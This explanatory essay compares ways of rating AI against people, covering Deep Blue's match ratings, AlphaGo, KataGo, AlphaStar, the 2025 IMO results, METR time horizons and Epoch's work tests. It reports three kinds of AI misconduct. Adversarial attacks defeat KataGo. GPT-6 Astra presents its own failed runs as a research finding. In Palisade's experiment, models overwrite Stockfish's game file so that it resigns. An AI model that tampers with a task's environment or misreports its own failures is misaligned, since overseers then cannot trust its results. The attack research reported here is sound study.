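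Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, and one of them loses half a pawn. With the values fitted to players rated 2700, the formula predicts that they will choose the worse move about 17% of the time. For players rated 2200, it predicts 22%. On the common test, the 2700 group has an expected error of 0.0572, which converts to a rating of 2689, and the 2200 group has an expected error of 0.0883, which converts to 2210.

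Regan and Haworth found that players with a given rating made moves of about the same quality in 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09. Ratings had inflated little, if at all, so it is reasonable to compare a 2006 engine's rating with one Kasparov reached years earlier.

### Why six games are still too few

Regan argued that analyzing moves rather than game results solves the problem of small samples, because 50 games contain about 1,500 important decisions. But ratings based on moves can still have wide margins of error. The future champion José Raúl Capablanca got a rating of 3001 for his 1919 match against Boris Kostić, based on 185 moves, with a margin of 183 points either way. Early tests suggested that such margins should be up to 1.4 times as wide, which would raise this one to as much as 256 points.

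Deep Blue and Kasparov each made 262 moves in New York. Excluding the first eight moves of each game leaves 214, and excluding the lopsided positions leaves fewer still. If each player's rating has a margin of about 180 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 255, even before the widening. The match score gave a range for that difference from 140 points in Kasparov's favour to 310 in Deep Blue's, which is a margin of about 225. We would therefore learn no more about who was stronger from grading the moves than from the match score.

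Larger samples can mislead as well. Kasparov's move-quality rating was 2487 in the first nine games of his 1984–85 match with Karpov and 3042 in the next 20, nearly all of which were draws. The error margins don't overlap, but it is implausible that he improved by 555 points in a few weeks. Quiet games probably offer fewer chances to make mistakes, so the rating partly reflects the kind of chess both players choose.

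The analysis was also limited by the strength of the engine used to evaluate the moves. Rybka 3 was the strongest engine of its day, but Kaufman, who helped design it, estimated that it would play at about 2750 when limited to 14 steps. Regan and Haworth concluded that 13 steps corresponded to between 2650 and 2700, below the strength of Kasparov and probably of Deep Blue. Scoring up to 50 moves in every position took six to eight hours per game, and a deeper search would have taken much longer.

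The formula also has a ceiling of 3571, the rating it gives a player who makes no errors. Regan defended a limit of about 3600 by arguing that perfect play cannot rate higher than that if a 2800 player can draw one game in 50 against it. Yet the Swedish list ended with three engines above 3571. Either the list's scale is stretched at the top or the formula does not hold so far beyond the players it was fitted to, and probably both are true. For now, the method cannot link engine ratings to human ones.

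Regan's 2012 compendium covers title matches back to the nineteenth century but has no entry for Deep Blue.

### A hobbyist's ratings for Deep Blue

In the forum post *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, the Danish hobbyist JBNielsen rated the quality of the moves in all twelve games between the two. He used Rybka 4 for 30 seconds a move, averaged the errors in each game and converted the averages into ratings. He began the post by advising readers not to take the experiment too seriously.

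| Games | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, all six | 2661 | 2713 | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| 1996, without the first game | About 2760 | About 2631 | Kasparov won 4–1 |
| 1997, all six | 2658 | 2837 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |

The second row, which follows from his other figures, shows why Deep Blue came out ahead in a match it lost. In the first game of 1996, Kasparov got 2168 and Deep Blue got 3123. More than half of Kasparov's total error in that game came from a single rook move, played when he was already almost two pawns behind. Regan and Haworth's scaling would have given that mistake much less weight.

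Nielsen's method treats mistakes in winning positions just as harshly. He also tried it on two games that Kasparov won against Deep Thought in 1989. It rated Kasparov's play in the first game at 1625, the level of a club player, mostly because he made careless moves after he was far ahead. The method is therefore weak evidence about a gap of 179 points.

Other choices also affected the results. Nielsen shortened three games whose scores became erratic near the end, and he replaced some scores where Rybka had treated a second repetition as a draw. He counted the opening moves, which Regan and Haworth leave out, so Deep Blue got credit for moves from its opening book. Kasparov lost 0.08 pawns in Rybka's scoring for opening one game with a knight move, a normal choice among grandmasters.

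The largest problem was how to treat a resignation. Kasparov resigned the second game of 1997 in a position that was probably drawn. This may have been his worst decision of the match, but it wasn't a move. Nielsen tried adding an imaginary blunder worth 20 pawns, and Kasparov's rating for that game fell to 1026. Including the blunder would lower his average for the match by nearly 300 points. Leaving it out, as Nielsen did, overstates how well he played.

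In the discussion that followed, Lyudmil Tsvetkov objected that an engine was better at recognizing another engine's good moves than a grandmaster's. He argued that Rybka found tactics that Kasparov missed but overlooked some of his good positional moves. He expected analysis with Houdini, which he considered a better positional engine, to raise Kasparov's rating and lower Deep Blue's. Nielsen thought this made little difference, since engines were by then strong enough to beat the best human players and a move was good or bad regardless of who played it.

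Nielsen's answer works for clear mistakes, because any engine will mark down a move that loses a rook. It is less convincing for the small differences that make up most of an average. Kasparov also chose some moves, such as 1.d3 in the third game of 1997, because they suited a game against a computer. An engine that grades such a move in isolation will rate it only as a slightly inferior opening. Repeating the analysis with several unrelated engines would settle the matter.

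Nielsen defended ratings that disagreed with the score by comparing chess with tennis, where a player can win a match 0–6, 0–6, 6–4, 6–4, 6–4 while winning fewer games than the opponent. He is right that better play doesn't always win. Schaeffer and Plaat made a similar argument in 1997, but in Kasparov's favour. Silver's work with Komodo, a later and stronger engine than Rybka 4, also favoured Kasparov, though only slightly.

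Silver's analysis deserves more weight than Nielsen's averages because he followed the critical positions in depth and published the lines. But neither includes a margin of error, and the quality of the moves does not settle who played better in 1997.

### How strong Deep Blue was

Estimates of Deep Blue's rating mostly fall between 2800 and 2900, but they are less independent than they look.

| Basis | Estimate for the 1997 machine |
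|---|---|
| Score against Kasparov | 2877, with a range of about 2680 to 3130 |
| Nielsen's analysis with Rybka 4 | 2837 |
| Marker on a chart in *A closer look at chess scalings* | 2900 |
| Extrapolation from its speed | About 3100 |

The first two depend on the same six games. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes its 2900 rating as "a bit arbitrarily set", slightly above Kasparov's because Deep Blue had narrowly beaten him.

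The last figure, 3100, starts from the Swedish list's rating of 2418 for the best PC engine at the end of 1997. Deep Blue examined about a thousand times as many positions a second as Rebel did on a PC in 1998. That is about ten doublings in speed, which would add 700 points at 70 points each. But the gain from each doubling falls as engines get faster, and Deep Blue ran different software, so the estimate is probably too high.

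Games against other engines might have given a better answer. In the discussion of Nielsen's ratings, one participant pointed out that Deep Blue's predecessors had regularly beaten other computers. The programmer Martin Sedlak was unimpressed because those machines had much faster hardware than their opponents, and he doubted that Deep Blue was good enough to beat a world champion. Another participant remembered Deep Thought and Deep Blue barely playing in computer tournaments. None of this evidence concerns the 1997 machine, which played only Kasparov in public.

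Modern engines give a clearer idea of how Deep Blue's software compared with what came later. *A closer look at chess scalings* took Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine rated 3302 on one engine list when it examined 17.5 million positions a move. It then played Stockfish against itself with half as much time, and repeated this with less and less computing power.

| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
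|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |

The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points, while one of the last lowered it by 335. On this scale, Stockfish would match Kasparov's peak by examining about 80,000 positions a move, which a good home computer could do in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in three minutes, more than 400,000 times as many.

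The comparison is rough because different engines count positions differently, and the 3302 rating comes from an engine list with the same uncertain link to human ratings. Playing an engine against itself may also exaggerate the effect of speed, as Tomic argued about games between similar programs. Even so, the experiment suggests that the home computers of 1997 were fast enough to play at the champion's level, but that the software to do so did not exist until nearly a decade later.

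## How later AI milestones settled the same choices

Like IBM, everyone who staged a contest between people and AI after 1997 had to choose an opponent, a number of games, a time limit and a judge. Some chose more carefully than IBM, and a few ran into problems that had not come up in chess.

### Two opponents in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Players compete for several international titles, so there was no single world champion to beat. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, first chose Lee Sedol of South Korea as its opponent. He had won 18 international titles but no longer led the rankings. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017, a newer version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, which gave anyone who thought Lee was past his best a second result to consider.

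The terms of the Seoul match required all five games, even if one side had already won. AlphaGo won the first three, so the match would otherwise have ended 3–0. Lee then won the fourth game, the only formal game anyone ever won against AlphaGo.

Neither score is strong evidence by itself. Go has no draws under the rules they used, and two equal players would produce a 4–1 or 5–0 result, in either direction, in 38% of five-game matches. The two matches combined give a score of 7–1, and equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided 7% of the time. Stronger evidence came around New Year 2017, when AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against leading professionals, including Ke, and won them all. An equal player would do that about once in a quintillion attempts. But these were fast games, and chess engines had also surpassed people at fast games before slower ones.

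Lee had about as little to prepare with as Kasparov had. He could study AlphaGo's five formal games from October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion, but DeepMind had improved the program since then. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke, much as IBM had retired Deep Blue. AlphaGo's retirement mattered less because other groups soon built very strong Go programs and released some of them for free.

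### Strong programs that lose to weak ones

KataGo, one of the free programs, had a weakness that no match against a professional had revealed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position they liked, and the program did not change while they trained the opponents. Kramnik had similar advantages when he practised against a frozen copy of Fritz.

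Their first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It scattered stones through KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, KataGo received no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. People usually agree at the end of a game that such stones are dead and remove them, so the wins depended on the scoring rules.

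The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent. That opponent got KataGo to build a ring of stones and captured the whole ring before KataGo detected the threat.

| KataGo's search before each move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% (1,052 games) |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move, yet it lost to an opponent that human amateurs had beaten. By the Elo formula, that opponent's 95.7% score against KataGo is a lead of about 540 points, which would make it the strongest Go player in the world by a wide margin. Ratings depend on the assumption that someone who beats a strong player will usually beat a weak one too, which was false in this case.

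People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the ring trick and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

Defences have had limited success. KataGo's developers trained it on positions of this type, but the weakness survived. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up, tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Testing the third defence required building the first professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a network design borrowed from image recognition. The program won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack, which a human expert could again reproduce. The original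 attacker, trained only against KataGo, still beat it in 2.5% of games.

Whether the ring trick undoes the milestone depends on the claim being made. The claim that a program is stronger than the best professionals describes results against people playing ordinary Go, and the trick doesn't change those results. But it is false that no person can beat KataGo, at least as it stood in these studies. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether the trick works on AlphaGo. Anti-computer play in chess was a milder version of the same problem, and engines overcame it by getting stronger, but KataGo's strength has not been enough to stop the ring trick.

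### How fast a program may click

In chess, speed matters because each player's time is limited. In StarCraft II, a video game of economic management and combat, both sides act continuously, so a player who gives orders faster has a direct advantage. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each in games DeepMind made public in January 2019.

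DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and reacted after about a third of a second. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure because people inflate their counts by clicking the same spot repeatedly, while AlphaStar's clicks were precise and its rate rose above 1,000 a minute during battles. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In a live game that month, MaNa beat a version that had to use the camera.

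The computer opponent also changed between games, as it had in 1997. Professionals faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game of a five-game series, so a weakness they found in one game might not be there in the next.

DeepMind changed the terms for its next test. AlphaStar had to use the camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. This limit prevented bursts of 1,000 actions a minute, or about 83 in five seconds, which an average had hidden. Wünsch approved the conditions. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the public ladder, which kept opponents from preparing against it. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

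The stricter terms made the result more believable but more modest. The remaining 0.2% of players included the world's best professionals, so AlphaStar had reached the game's Grandmaster league without showing that it could beat the champion. Some players still thought its accuracy with the mouse was unfair. Limiting clicks cannot make a program's control identical to a human hand's, so the designers of such a test have to decide which physical handicaps to keep.

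### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had scored 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal threshold, by solving the first five problems. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects the companies' statements and the reactions to them, so readers can compare the conditions.

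| | Students | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4½ hours a day | The same | The same |
| Outside help | None | Solutions to earlier problems and general hints supplied beforehand | No tools or internet |
| Several attempts at once | No | Yes, the model explored solutions in parallel | Not described in detail |
| Judges | IMO coordinators | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree |

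Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former gold medallist, responded with a thought experiment about a team of six students. Their leader might give them days for each problem, rewrite the questions, let them use computers and textbooks, or steer them away from dead ends. The students might work together, or each write a solution and let the leader submit only the best. If nobody found a good solution, the leader could withdraw without telling anyone. A team that normally struggled to win bronze might reliably reach gold under some of these formats, although the students would still have written every answer. Tao therefore declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods nobody had disclosed in advance.

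His last two conditions are the hardest for outsiders to check. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* objects that models often generate several solutions and pick the strongest, which is like letting a group of students confer before handing in one paper. A company that had tried and failed could also have stayed silent, so the public might have heard only from the winners. An engine tester who stops when ahead creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

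*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that these details matter when comparing models but hardly affect the main result. Almost any high-school student given most of Tao's concessions would still score zero. Computers can also run many copies of a model at once in ordinary use, so a test that forbade this would understate what they can do. This reasoning is right if the question is what AI can do. But finding out whether the model beat the students at their own contest requires testing it under the students' conditions, and the word "gold" suggests that comparison.

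OpenAI's proofs were marked differently from the students', but this caused less trouble than one might expect. At the Olympiad, coordinators apply a detailed scheme and agree each student's marks with the team's leaders, a process that vEnhance, a blogger who has worked as a coordinator, describes as collaborative. OpenAI chose its own judges, but it also published the proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again. Nobody could check the conditions under which the proofs were produced, because a correct proof doesn't show how many drafts the company threw away.

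The companies also argued about timing. Those that worked with the IMO had agreed to delay their announcements. OpenAI was not part of that agreement and published after the closing ceremony but before Google. Its researcher Noam Brown said a board member had asked only that it wait for the ceremony.

A medal is an awkward threshold as well, because the cut-off depends on how the students do. In 2024 a Google system scored 28, one point short of that year's gold. In 2025 gold required 35, and both models scored exactly that, so one mark fewer would have meant silver. The particular problems mattered even more, because six problems, like six games, are a small sample. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter article from a group that tracks AI progress, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond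 anything it had solved. With no problems of intermediate difficulty, the exam could barely measure an improvement.

### Half the time, or nearly always

The rules of a chess match didn't need to set how reliably the engine must win, because the side with more points took the match. For ordinary tasks, evaluators have to choose a success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given probability. The headline figure uses 50%.

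To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is ½. This is the Elo curve in another form, with a model playing against tasks whose "ratings" are the logarithms of their lengths.

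GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how much the threshold matters. As tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.81, which is enough to extend the curve.

| Success rate required | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes, by extending the curve |
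| 99% | About 30 seconds, by extending the curve |

The last row is little more than a calculation. METR gives no 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 50% figure is ambiguous in a way that a chess score is not. It might mean that the model can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. GPT-5 fell between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again would help.

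By November 2026, measured horizons were much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or nine months at that pace. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the first estimates were 14½ hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a factor of 14, or almost 14 months. So a milestone such as "AI can do a day's work" moves by roughly a year if its author requires 80% success instead of 50%, assuming both horizons grow at the same rate, as they roughly have so far.

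The absolute figures are also uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours after METR fixed an error, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Similarly, the yearly gain on the Swedish chess list was much better established than the level. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts a date by a little over four months, which is less than the choice of threshold does.

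The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

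All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update also included work that needs judgment, and the results there were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data from inside two AI companies. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam is a critic making a case and the company figures come from different kinds of work, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to noise.

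### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmark results into one number, much as a chess rating combines the results of many games. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then gave both models tasks that Epoch's employees do and graded the output by hand. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

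This is partly because one number can hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the index for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Both models still scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks in October. The 17-point gap opened within one round of releases and barely showed in the index.

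Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders set the percentages by checking the work against the list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over, while 65% means the task failed and someone has to repair the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who did that would have to start again, however good the rest of the report was.

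None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. Fable leads Astra by 17 points on average score, but the two tie on the number of tasks done to standard. Both measures accurately summarize the same grading, so the forecast "AI performs as well as Epoch's staff" would be ambiguous unless it specified which one counts.

The test's design also tends to keep that second score low. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a task that no longer separates the models is reasonable, but if the list excludes tasks AI has mastered, it can't show how much of the job AI has taken over.

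Another group of graders ranked the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though it called the model bad at software engineering. The two rankings could both be right, because "real work" is as loose a phrase as "the champion" was between 1993 and 2006, when chess had two rival world titles.

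### A bet won twice

When forecasters bet, a disputed phrase can decide who gets paid. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that AI image generators would soon handle complicated requests. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a generator got every detail right in at least one of ten tries for at least three of the five prompts.

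Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people at the time, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Readers objected to the substitution and disputed whether details in some of the pictures were right. The terms named another blogger, Gwern, as judge of any disagreement, but did not cover changes to the prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open. In 2025 he ran the original prompts through a newer OpenAI model and claimed the win again.

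Waiting settled the bet because image generators improved fast enough to make the argument irrelevant. They passed the test either in September 2022 or at some later date that nobody was required to record, depending on how strictly one reads the terms.

Questions about METR's horizons carry a similar risk. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below 15 and a 20% chance of one above 40. The 95% range for Opus 4.6, published weeks later, covered all three numbers. In an informal poll about the same date, METR's staff gave only about a 60% chance that such a question would have a clear answer. The November figure of 27 hours is above Cotra's median, but it comes from a new set of tasks, so a strict reader could question whether it is the same measure.

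### Which system counts, in chess again

Dedicated engines settled the question for chess long ago, but it can arise again when a forecast is worded in terms of "AI" or "a language model". General-purpose language models write their moves as text, usually without searching through future positions. The best-known tests are from the summer of 2025. In July Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated player but no longer its champion, beat ChatGPT in a casual game without losing a piece. In August OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for language models with a 4–0 victory over xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok at about 800.

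Carlsen's rating was more than 1,600 points above his guess for o3. By the Elo formula, o3 would score about one point in 10,000 games against him. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and later ones are far better at other kinds of reasoning, so these games show only how well such models played in mid-2025.

The models in that tournament could not consult an engine. With access to a computer, a model could download Stockfish and beat any living champion, regardless of how well it understood chess itself. A model that proposed an illegal move got three more chances before it forfeited the game. Under the Laws of Chess, a person loses on the second illegal move, and some of the models would rarely have finished a game under that rule.

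Some programs fall in between, such as a transformer (the type of network that language models use) that DeepMind trained in 2024 on 10 million games scored by Stockfish. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead. It had the design of a language model but could only play chess. Whether it counts depends on whether the criterion is based on the design, the range of abilities or the tools allowed.

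Language models have also won at chess by tampering with the game's files, which no chess organizer had to forbid in 1997. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told several models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer it ran on. Some overwrote the saved position with one that was losing for Stockfish, and Stockfish resigned.
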